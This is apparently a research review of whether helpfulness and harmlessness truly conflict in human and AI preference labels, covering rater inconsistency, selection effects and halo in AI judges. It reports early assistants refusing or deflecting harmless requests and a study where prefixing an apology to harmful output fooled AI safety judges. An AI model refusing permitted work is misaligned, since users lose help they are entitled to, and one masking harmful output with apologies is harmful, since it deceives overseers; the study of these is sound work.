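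As mentioned earlier, preferences in this dataset correlated 0.90 with the differences between helpfulness scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found a much weaker link. They took 720 response pairs from Bai and colleagues' data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Thirty-three annotators rated each response's quality from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses in each pair. Annotators' choices correlated only 0.55 with the differences between their own ratings.

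Differences in procedure probably account for much of the gap between 0.90 and 0.55. Wang's annotators chose a response right after scoring both, so they could easily make the choice match the scores, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev shuffled the items between the two tasks. The 0.90 figure also uses averages of the three most similar annotations, which contain less random error than the individual answers Dsouza and Kovatchev compared.

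Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and preferences may measure different things, but their data can't show whether they do, because nobody did the same task twice. A person's ratings and choices agreed in 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as an answer, while two people doing the same task agreed in 54% to 59%. If people making the same choices a second time would also have contradicted themselves about 40% of the time, the change of format had no effect. The study gives some reason to doubt the common belief that preferences are more reliable than ratings, since annotators agreed with each other about equally well in both formats.

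### Ceilings and coarse scales

Coarse scales need not weaken correlations much, provided that raters use the whole scale. If a quality follows a bell curve and raters divide the answers evenly among five scores, the scores still correlate 0.94 with the quality itself. The wording and type of scale can matter more than the number of points, as in the RankME experiment.

Ceiling effects are a bigger problem, because most answers to ordinary questions are harmless and get the top harmlessness score. Suppose only the worst 5% fall below it, and all get the same lower score. Even without rating mistakes, the scores would then correlate only 0.47 with true harmlessness. A true correlation of −0.6 between harmlessness and helpfulness would appear as −0.28, and a weaker one could easily go unnoticed.

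Some projects avoid the ceiling by using prompts written to provoke harmful answers, though this changes which responses enter the data. Others could add more levels at the top of the scale, for example by distinguishing a safe answer from one that also warns about a less obvious danger.

Whether bunched scores are a problem depends on what the scores are for. Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026), in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, reviewed research on how managers rate nurses. Evaluations of nurse anaesthetists showed that uniform scores lose information and make rankings less trustworthy. Tumeh and colleagues add that this matters only when someone needs to tell the nurses apart, not when the aim is to check that each one meets a standard. A harmlessness scale on which nearly every answer scores 4 may therefore work well as a safety check but be almost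 useless for measuring a trade-off.

### Do raters give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no opinion for question order, screen layout or answer format to distort. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, again out of 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

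Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing a project's inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the mean rating by over 13 points.

To measure consistency, they had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept the labels all three agreed on. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the ratings, while a lower ratio means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme alike. They then split the annotators at the median ratio.

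The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by less than that, about 6.6 points if both halves rated equally many prompts.

The 18.6% figure may also overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the majority for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it for 11. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of prompts, which is still a lot for a dataset meant to define what counts as harmful.

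The more serious objection is that filtering may remove real disagreement. For example, one prompt about self-harm might come from someone who wants to support a friend, and another might ask for methods. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 has read them carefully but counts as inconsistent because the ratings differ so much, while one who rates both 90 because of the topic counts as consistent. This could also explain why the consistent annotators were stricter, since someone who marks everything on a sensitive theme as harmful will have a high average and little variation.

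Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude any one group. It does remove people with more permissive standards, whatever their background. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

PluriHarms has only harm ratings of prompts, so it can't show how filtering annotators changes the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the removed annotators were mostly guessing, the correlation should move away from zero. If they were the ones who could tell a risky answer from a safe one on the same topic, filtering could hide a conflict. High agreement after filtering doesn't show which happened, because removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the removed judgements were mistakes. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, agreement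 rose from 0.49 to 0.88 as Wang and colleagues removed outlying annotations and then whole pairs on which people disagreed.

Showing annotators some items twice is a better test. Someone who gives the same unusual rating both times probably means it, but may have no settled view if the two ratings are very different. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating both the helpfulness and harmlessness questions for these items would also help researchers estimate how far random error has pulled the correlation between the two toward zero.

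## Can the choice of prompts and responses create an apparent conflict?

Raters who make no mistakes can still produce labels in which two objectives seem to conflict, if a project gives them prompts or responses that make conflict likely. The most influential evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, can be doubted for this reason.

### Two sets of conversations

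Bai's crowdworkers picked the better reply in one set of conversations and the more harmful reply in another, a task known as red-teaming. The reply they chose at each turn became part of the conversation, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the red-teaming ones tended to become more harmful. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, with better models, added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

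The researchers then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. The worse-than-chance results mentioned earlier came from the models at the two ends of this range, and Bai and colleagues took them as evidence that the two objectives are "anti-correlated".

Since no pair has both labels, the test can't measure a correlation between them. It does show that a rule learned from one kind of conversation can fail badly on another. Suppose a reward model trained on red-teaming data learns only to score refusals above compliance. This works well when someone wants help planning a bank robbery. But when someone asks for a cake recipe, the model always scores a refusal above the recipe, so its accuracy on such pairs is 0%. The cake request involves no trade-off, because the recipe harms nobody. The robbery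 request involves none either if we accept Askell and colleagues' definition, under which declining to help a bank robber is not a failure of helpfulness. Under that definition, the model does far worse than chance on the cake pairs even though neither request involves a conflict.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the general problem as confounding. When people write their own prompts and then judge the replies, whatever led them to ask may also affect what they prefer. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon, so their choices are a poor guide to which answers other people would prefer. In Anthropic's data, a worker's task determined both the kind of prompt and the question about the replies, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

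The result also depends heavily on the test. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data got 49.5% of helpfulness comparisons right, which is about chance rather than below it, while a model trained on the helpfulness data got 72.6%. The harmlessness-only reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained averaged 16% on one set of helpfulness pairs and 74% on another. This variation suggests that the models learned something like a preference for cautious replies, which lowers their accuracy on some tests and raises it on others.

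Good results from mixed training don't rule out a conflict either. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both datasets may first classify the conversation and then score the reply accordingly. The two kinds of conversation are easy to tell apart. Given ten harmful examples, one of their detectors could pick the harmful input out of a random pair about 94% of the time. Larger models may be better at this, since when the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. But a model that classifies conversations perfectly could do well on both tests even if the objectives conflicted on every prompt, because no pair in the data has two labels that could contradict each other.

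### The missing good answers

Bai and colleagues blamed part of the tension on how they had collected the data. Many of their early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt, and is easier to learn than being useful. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it.

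The data hardly ever showed a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, because the conversation continued from the more harmful reply. After the first turn, the models never learned what such an answer might look like. Asking which reply was more harmful did not itself cause this, since labeling A as more harmful also labels B as less harmful. The researchers chose this design because they wanted to explore how badly the models could behave. Also, in early trials, workers who had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply found the task confusing and often made mistakes.

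*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), a later study of the data, supports this diagnosis. Yeh, Tao and colleagues had three annotators re-examine 160 of Anthropic's pairs, half of them from the harmlessness data. Unlike the original workers, the annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". They called both replies bad in a significant share of the harmlessness pairs. Of all the pairs judged "both are bad", 39% had harmful suggestions in both replies, such as ways to cheat in an exam, and another 36% had misinformation or irrelevant material in both. Yeh's team grouped pairs by how far eight reward models agreed with the labels and drew equally from each group, so we can't estimate from the sample how common such pairs are in the full dataset. The GPT-4 check of PKU-SafeRLHF, described earlier, found the same problem on a larger scale.

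Leaving out one type of answer can make a conflict look absolute. Suppose a dataset contains only compliant answers, which score 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and bare refusals, which score 1 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. The correlation is −1. If hostage-negotiator answers are added so that all three types are equally common, and raters count a good explanation as help and give these answers 4 on both criteria, the correlation weakens to −0.5. There is no longer a strict trade-off, because the hostage-negotiator answers get the top score on both.

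### The conflict that remains

The missing answers help explain why the assistants refused too much, but some requests would still be harmful even if those answers were supplied. Bai and colleagues still expected a real tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and thought that caution might reduce performance somewhat. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness to those trained for both.

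Even that result may depend on the prompts. In a separate test, the researchers hired professional writers to write both requests and ideal replies. Crowdworkers preferred the reply from the assistant trained on both objectives to the writer's reply 56% of the time, but preferred the helpfulness-only assistant's reply to the writer's only 51% of the time. Bai's team suspected that the writers' prompts, which were rarely adversarial, caused the reversal.

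In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies to red-teaming prompts up to four times, and scored every version with one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. The harmlessness score rose with each revision and the helpfulness score fell. This is better evidence of a conflict than the earlier test because both scores applied to the same responses to the same prompts. However, the helpfulness reward model had been trained on ordinary requests, where a reply that declines is usually the worse one. It might have given a lower score to a good explanation of why hacking into a neighbour's wifi is wrong simply because the reply did not give instructions.

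In the same paper, workers comparing assistants for harmlessness were given a new instruction to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness gap between assistants trained for helpfulness alone and those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than in the earlier study. The researchers think the new instruction caused this, although they had also changed the workforce and the starting point for training. If they are right, some of the original advantage in harmlessness came from workers favoring evasive replies.

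### Simpson's paradox

Pooling responses to different prompts can also create or hide a conflict. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship across a whole population disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example for text. It uses human error annotations for machine translations of 11,219 short passages, mostly single sentences, with about ten translations of each. Each translation started with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency, and lost five points for a major error, one for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation. Across the whole collection, accuracy and fluency correlated +0.39. Among translations of the same sentence, most correlations were negative, and significantly more so than when the scores were shuffled within each sentence.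 In a smaller collection by student translators, the overall correlation was close to zero (−0.09), and most within-sentence correlations were again negative.

One of the English sentences was "I issued you a refund of the book". Five of its eight German translations got full marks for fluency, but all five lost points for accuracy. The two that got full marks for accuracy had the lowest fluency scores, 23 and 24. The correlation between fluency and accuracy across the eight translations was −0.76.

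A likely reason for the positive overall correlation is that some sentences are harder than others. Any system can translate a short, plain sentence accurately and fluently, while a long technical one invites both kinds of error. If the same share b of the variance in each quality comes from differences between prompts (here, sentences), then

overall correlation = b × (correlation between prompt averages) + (1 − b) × (correlation within prompts)

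For example, suppose b is 0.6, the prompt averages correlate +0.85, and the qualities correlate −0.3 within prompts. The overall correlation is then 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = +0.39, the same as in the translation data.

The reversal can also make helpfulness and harmlessness appear to conflict. Suppose a dataset mixes requests for weapons, which a model answers in useful but dangerous detail, with medical questions, which it answers safely but too cautiously to help much. Within each prompt, the better-written answers might be both more helpful and less harmful. If helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at +0.3 within prompts but their prompt averages correlate at −0.85, the overall correlation becomes −0.39, and the apparent conflict comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

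The choice of prompts has a large effect on scores. *SuperHF* (2023) used a single reward model to score several models' answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Every model scored lower on the harmlessness prompts. One that had been through standard preference training averaged −0.46 on helpfulness prompts and −3.05 on harmlessness prompts, a difference larger than the spread of its scores within either set.

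### Measuring conflict within a prompt

An assistant can choose its response but not the request, so the relevant correlation between objectives is the one among responses to the same prompt, as Lim and colleagues argue for translation. If a user asks how to stop taking sleeping tablets, it doesn't matter that answers about cake recipes score well on both objectives.

To calculate it from ratings, researchers can subtract each prompt's average helpfulness score from the helpfulness scores of its responses, do the same for harmlessness, and then correlate what is left across all prompts. With only two responses per prompt, it makes no sense to calculate a separate correlation for each prompt, because two points always give +1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Researchers can instead use the differences between the two responses. If d_H is the difference in helpfulness and d_S the difference in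 harmlessness, then

within-prompt correlation = Σ(d_H × d_S) / √(Σd_H² × Σd_S²)

where each sum runs over all the pairs. A preference pair already compares two responses to one prompt, so the correlation that an earlier section calculated from the share of pairs in conflict needs no further correction. The 0.85 and 0.94 that NVIDIA published for helpfulness and correctness do mix differences between prompts with differences within them.

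For reward models, the correction is essential. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. The preference labels therefore can't determine whether answers to one prompt should score higher overall than answers to another. If researchers correlate the raw scores of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model across prompts, they may largely be measuring these arbitrary levels. (This also makes it hard to say how much of the gap in *SuperHF* reflects worse answers.)

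The mix of prompts can still affect the correlation after each prompt's average is removed, because the conflict may be stronger for some prompts than for others. Suppose the two labels disagree on 60% of pairs for prompts written to provoke harm and on 10% for ordinary ones. The correlation is −0.2 if all the prompts are provocative, +0.3 if half are, and +0.79 if one in a hundred is. Each figure is correct for its mix, so a project should report the two kinds of prompt separately.

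Averages for whole models can mislead in a similar way. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) extends the argument of Lim's team to models trained on preferences. It compares a text's reward with how probable the text was under the original model. The two can rise together across individual texts, yet trade off in averages over large collections of texts. A chart with one point per model therefore can't show how two qualities relate among a single model's possible responses.

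### Keeping only the good responses

Developers often discard poor responses before anyone labels them, and this can create a negative correlation between two qualities even among responses to a single prompt. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's bias. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) explains it with a college that admits people for either athletic or academic ability. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, they are negatively correlated among students, because the college has turned away everyone who has neither.

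The effect is easy to calculate when the two qualities follow bell curves with equal variances. Selecting on their sum reduces the variance of the sum but leaves the variance of their difference alone. Let v be the share of the sum's variance that remains. If the qualities were unrelated before selection, then

correlation after selection = (v − 1) / (v + 1)

Keeping the top half leaves v = 0.363 and a correlation of −0.47. Keeping the top tenth leaves v = 0.169 and a correlation of −0.71. For qualities with an initial correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

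correlation after selection = (v(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)) / (v(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ))

| Correlation among all responses | Among the top half by sum | Among the top tenth by sum |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.53 | +0.21 |
| +0.5 | +0.04 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 |
| −0.3 | −0.67 | −0.83 |

So two objectives that clearly go together, with a correlation of +0.5, look opposed once a project keeps only the best tenth of responses.

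Real projects select this strongly. In Anthropic's second round of data collection, the model usually generated 16 replies and showed the worker the one that a reward model scored highest. If that reward model gave equal weight to two unrelated qualities, they would correlate about −0.54 among the winning replies. Selection can also create a negative correlation when researchers compare models instead of responses. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that among reward models with strong overall abilities, those that do well on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness. This may be a real conflict, but looking only at models that are strong overall would produce some of the pattern even without one.

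*A Mechanism for Entanglement?* points out that correlations of this kind don't support counterfactuals, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if someone improved a response. A student at the college who trains harder does not become worse at mathematics. Likewise, adding a useful detail to a selected response doesn't have to make it more harmful.

Someone who must pick from a fixed shortlist still has to choose between helpfulness and safety when the most helpful answer isn't the safest. But if helpfulness and safety are unrelated, the choice gets easier as the model generates more candidates. Among 10,000 candidates, an average of one will be in the top 1% on both.

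### Does selection explain the translation result?

Selection on quality probably explains part of the negative correlation in translation. Lim and colleagues' argument for expecting a trade-off itself relies on selection. They measure accuracy by how probable the original sentence is given the translation, and fluency by how probable the translation is on its own. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is proportional to the probability of the translation given the original. A good translator considers only translations for which this probability is near its maximum. Among those, the product is nearly constant, so a translation with higher accuracy must have lower fluency.

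They tested the argument in a simulation that replaced sentences with lists of numbers drawn from bell curves. For each simulated sentence, they generated 10,000 candidate translations and calculated the correlation among the best tenth and among all of them. The trade-off was stronger among the best tenth. But except in the simplest version, where each sentence was a single number, most sentences still showed a trade-off among all candidates, so selection doesn't account for all of the conflict in the simulation.

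How far this carries over to the human scores is doubtful. For real sentences, the strength of the trade-off in the model's probabilities barely correlated with its strength in the human scores (0.02 in the larger collection and 0.003 in the smaller). The human scores also came from a strongly selected set, since the machine translations were entries in the field's main competition. More than half had full marks for accuracy, and more than half for fluency.

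The scoring method may have added to the effect, because each error normally lowers the score on only one of the two criteria. Suppose ten translations of a sentence each have one minor error, which concerns accuracy in some and fluency in others. Their accuracy and fluency scores are then either 24 and 25 or 25 and 24, and the correlation is −1. Yet no translator had to sacrifice fluency for accuracy, and a translation without errors would score 25 on both. The scores therefore show that the direction of a correlation can depend on whether we compare translations of the same sentence or of different sentences, but they are weaker evidence that greater accuracy requires less fluency. To find out how much selection contributes, researchers could have annotators also score deliberately mediocre translations of the same sentences.

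### Too little variation

Selection can also make a real conflict hard to see. If nearly all the responses are about equally harmless, harmlessness can't have much of a relationship with anything. This is restricted range. When a project selects on one quality alone, so that its standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation r normally becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = −0.6 and u = 1/3, the result is −0.24. Unlike selection on the sum of two qualities, this kind of selection weakens the correlation but doesn't change its sign.

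Restricted range becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because the differences between responses shrink while raters' errors may not. In Anthropic's three rounds of data, from the earliest models to the best, the final reward model agreed with workers on 74%, 70% and 67% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

In the earlier model of a rating, more uniform answers can hide a trade-off. Suppose two qualities each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of −0.5, while the rater's overall impression has a variance of 0.2 and each error a variance of 0.5. The ratings then correlate −0.18. Now suppose a better model writes more uniform answers, so that the variance of each quality drops to 0.25 and nothing else changes. The ratings now correlate +0.08. The true correlation is still −0.5, but the qualities vary so little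 that the rater's overall impression outweighs the conflict between them. A project that finds less conflict in a newer model's answers should therefore check whether the answers have become more alike.

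## Do AI judges mix up criteria as human raters do?

Language models now produce many labels, often giving several scores in response to one prompt. GPT-4, for example, scored every response in UltraFeedback. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o was given definitions of six criteria in one prompt and scored each piece of feedback on all six. Developers also use such scores as rewards in training, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. The survey's definition of a rubric requires the criteria to be independent, but a judge that scores them together may not treat them that way.

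A language model generates text in sequence, so each score it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model gave each news summary four scores in a single output. The coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence came later in the order. The earlier scores apparently influenced the later ones, but lower agreement with experts doesn't show whether the later scores became more or less similar to the earlier ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also cites evidence that AI judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

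*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports the experiment that most closely matches the three objectives. AI judges gave an overall preference and separate preferences for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models' average scores, style correlated perfectly with overall preference. This suggests a halo effect but doesn't establish one, because averages don't show how the judges scored individual responses, and most models had nearly identical safety scores. The paper also counts completeness towards both honesty and helpfulness, so those two objectives overlap by definition.

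### Twelve AI judges and the essays they marked

*LLM Judges as Raters* makes a more direct comparison with people. Its author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for a Brazilian national exam, on five competencies. Each model scored every essay three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that each had scores from two trained human raters. (The provider withdrew the twelfth model during the study.)

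The judges differed most in severity. On the exam's 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge's average was 219 points above the most severe one's, yet all twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). An update also changed severity, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, or 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human scores. If an update lowered the scores on two unrelated criteria by that much, and half of a project's labels came from each version, the scores on the two criteria would correlate at +0.12.

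To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each competency. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model uses these estimates to predict every score.
2. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves a residual, which shows how much better or worse the rater scored the essay than expected.
3. For each rater, the residuals on every pair of competencies give a correlation, and the average of these correlations is the rater's residual halo.

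A judge who gives an essay higher scores than expected on grammar, argument and structure will have high residual halo. The judges' raw scores on different competencies correlate at 0.48 to 0.79, and much of that is probably because the competencies really do vary together. The method is meant to remove this true covariation.

In the planned comparison, residual halo averaged 0.26 for the AI judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for the human raters on two sets of English essays. The plan required a gap of more than 0.10, and the result exceeded that by only 0.016. But the two groups marked different essays, in different languages and on different criteria.

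Sunkavalli therefore had the AI judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and fitted one Rasch model to everyone's scores for each set. The result was the opposite of the earlier one.

| Essay set | AI judges: median and range | The two human raters, calibrated with the judges | The same human raters, calibrated without the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00–0.07 |
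| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

No AI judge had more residual halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that the follow-up was a response to an outside review. Perhaps no one would have asked for a second comparison if the planned one had failed.

### Why the same people have two halo scores

Adding the AI judges to the analysis raised the human raters' residual halo from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the human raters' scores were the same. Residuals depend on the estimates of how good each essay was, and adding the judges changed those estimates.

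A simplified version that uses plain averages instead of the Rasch model shows how this can happen. Suppose each rater scores four traits, and each score is the essay's true quality plus the rater's overall impression and a random error. The impression and each error have a variance of 0.5, and impressions are independent across raters. With two raters, each rater's impression makes up half of the average impression included in the essay's estimated quality. Subtracting the estimate therefore removes much of the halo, and the residuals correlate at 0.27. With 13 raters who behave the same way, each impression contributes little to the estimate, and the residuals correlate at 0.47.

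In the follow-up, eleven of the 13 raters of each essay were AI judges. This creates a more serious problem if the same things tend to impress all the judges. Suppose the judges share 0.4 of the 0.5 variance in their impressions, while the two human raters' impressions are independent. The calibration then counts most of the judges' shared impression as essay quality. As a result, the residual halo is 0.16 for the judges and 0.59 for the people, even though both groups' impressions vary equally.

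The follow-up is therefore weak evidence that AI judges show less halo than people. It compares everyone with a standard that the judges mostly set, so anything real that people noticed in the essays but all the judges missed would count as human halo. Residual halo values from separate studies are even less comparable, because they depend on the essays, the criteria and the other raters.

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, and this test doesn't rely on comparing AI judges with human raters. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test was not in the original plan, and separate calls could also have lowered the correlations by adding random error. Still, it is the best direct evidence that asking an AI judge for several scores together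 adds to halo.

### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) examined individual verdicts instead of correlations. It defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the prompt. The study tested four open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters on three datasets. HealthBench contains medical conversations, each with its own checklist. ResearchQA contains answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4. FLASK contains responses to general requests, scored from 1 to 5 on three skills.

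The main test compared each verdict from a prompt with a single criterion to the verdict from a prompt with the full list, up to ten criteria. The other tests shuffled the list, compared shorter lists with longer ones, and added irrelevant criteria from other conversations. These are the main results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

| Dataset | Verdicts that stayed the same | Responses with every verdict unchanged |
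|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK | 70.1% | 41% |

The 36% is less bad than it sounds, because if each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, only 30% of responses with ten criteria would keep all their verdicts. The HealthBench test set also had only about 50 conversations. But random variation between runs can't explain the changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. Interference also grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, the average change in Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

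Interference between criteria can push their scores apart (contrast) as well as pull them together (halo). In one FLASK example, a judge gave an answer 3 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it scored them together. So we can't infer from frequent changes in verdicts whether joint scoring raises or lowers the correlation between criteria.

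The proposed fix, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, trains a model to reason about each criterion in a long list as it would if that criterion were alone. During training, the model writes one evaluation covering all the criteria. A slowly updated copy then processes the reasoning on each criterion without the others, and training moves the model's predictions closer to the copy's. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, the share of responses with every verdict unchanged rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B improved on ResearchQA and FLASK but not on HealthBench.

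The method assumes that a verdict on one criterion alone is the right target, but the paper's own results give some reason to doubt this. Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged the whole list and 72.9% when it judged one criterion at a time. After training, its whole-list agreement fell to 73.1%. Llama-3.1-8B also agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it started from the whole list, while the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly less often. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, but consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate. The researchers accept that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

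### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric?

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judging criteria separately with judging them together, and checked both against human labels. Three inexpensive commercial models judged 1,021 texts from nine datasets, including HealthBench, HelpSteer2 and learners' essays. They made 5,003 judgements one criterion at a time, then repeated them eight days later with each text's whole rubric in one request. The researchers also sent a tenth of the whole-rubric requests twice, to measure how many verdicts changed when the request stayed the same.

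| Judge | Verdicts that differed between the two approaches | Verdicts that differed when an identical request ran again | Estimated extra change from the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

The first column covers all the texts, while the other two cover only the repeated tenth, so the last column is not the difference between the first two. Scoring the criteria together changed verdicts more often than a rerun did, although an unannounced model update during the eight days could have contributed.

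The changes rarely affected accuracy. The researchers compared accuracy for each judge on each dataset, and two of the 27 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. Both favoured the whole rubric, which raised accuracy on the learners' essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Luna's accuracy on long answers to general questions fell by 5.3 points, but this result passed only one of two significance tests. Separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

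These accuracy figures are not evidence against a halo effect, because a judge can match more human labels and still score the criteria too similarly. Luna's essay results are a possible example. With the whole rubric, its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion but rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary. Accuracy became more even across the traits, as it might if one impression had influenced all the scores. But the whole rubric also made Luna more lenient overall, which could explain much of the change. A direct test would compare the correlations between traits under the two approaches.

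### AI annotators and the layout of the task

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) is an AI counterpart to the five-layout experiment by Kern and colleagues. Seven models each labelled the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of twelve task designs. The designs varied whether the model gave both labels in one call, whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it stated its confidence.

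Median agreement between repeated runs of the same design was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.76 when the design changed but the model stayed the same. Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor check on its labels, because a model can give the same answer every time with one layout and a different answer with another.

Reiter and colleagues left the designs that asked for confidence out of the comparison with people, since no human rater had to state it. The share of tweets marked as offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across the AI designs and 3.3 across the human layouts. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7.

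This doesn't establish that a typical model is more sensitive to layout than a typical person. Each human percentage averages over nearly 200 workers, so their individual reactions to a design partly cancel out, while the AI figure includes each model's own reaction. The designs also differed between the two groups. But most projects use one AI judge instead of 200, so the larger AI figure is the relevant one for them.

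Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that models marked as offensive by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. One possible reason is that people could save effort by ticking only one box, while the prompt required the models to write out both labels.

The models also differed from one another. Asking both questions in one call, again with offensive language first, lowered GPT-4o-mini's hate speech labels by 5.5 points and raised Mistral Large 3's by 11.7. A developer can't predict how an AI judge will react from a test on people or on another model. Reiter and colleagues have published every label, so anyone could calculate how the hate speech and offensive language labels correlate under each design.

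### An apology can look like safety

Style can affect harmlessness labels even when the judge has only one question to answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) copied 4,606 responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and began each copy with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The rest of the text stayed the same. In one example, the apology is followed by the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory.

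Eleven AI judges compared each original with its copy and could call them equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic copy, whose share of wins exceeded the original's by 97 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the gap was 83 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus treated the two as nearly equal.

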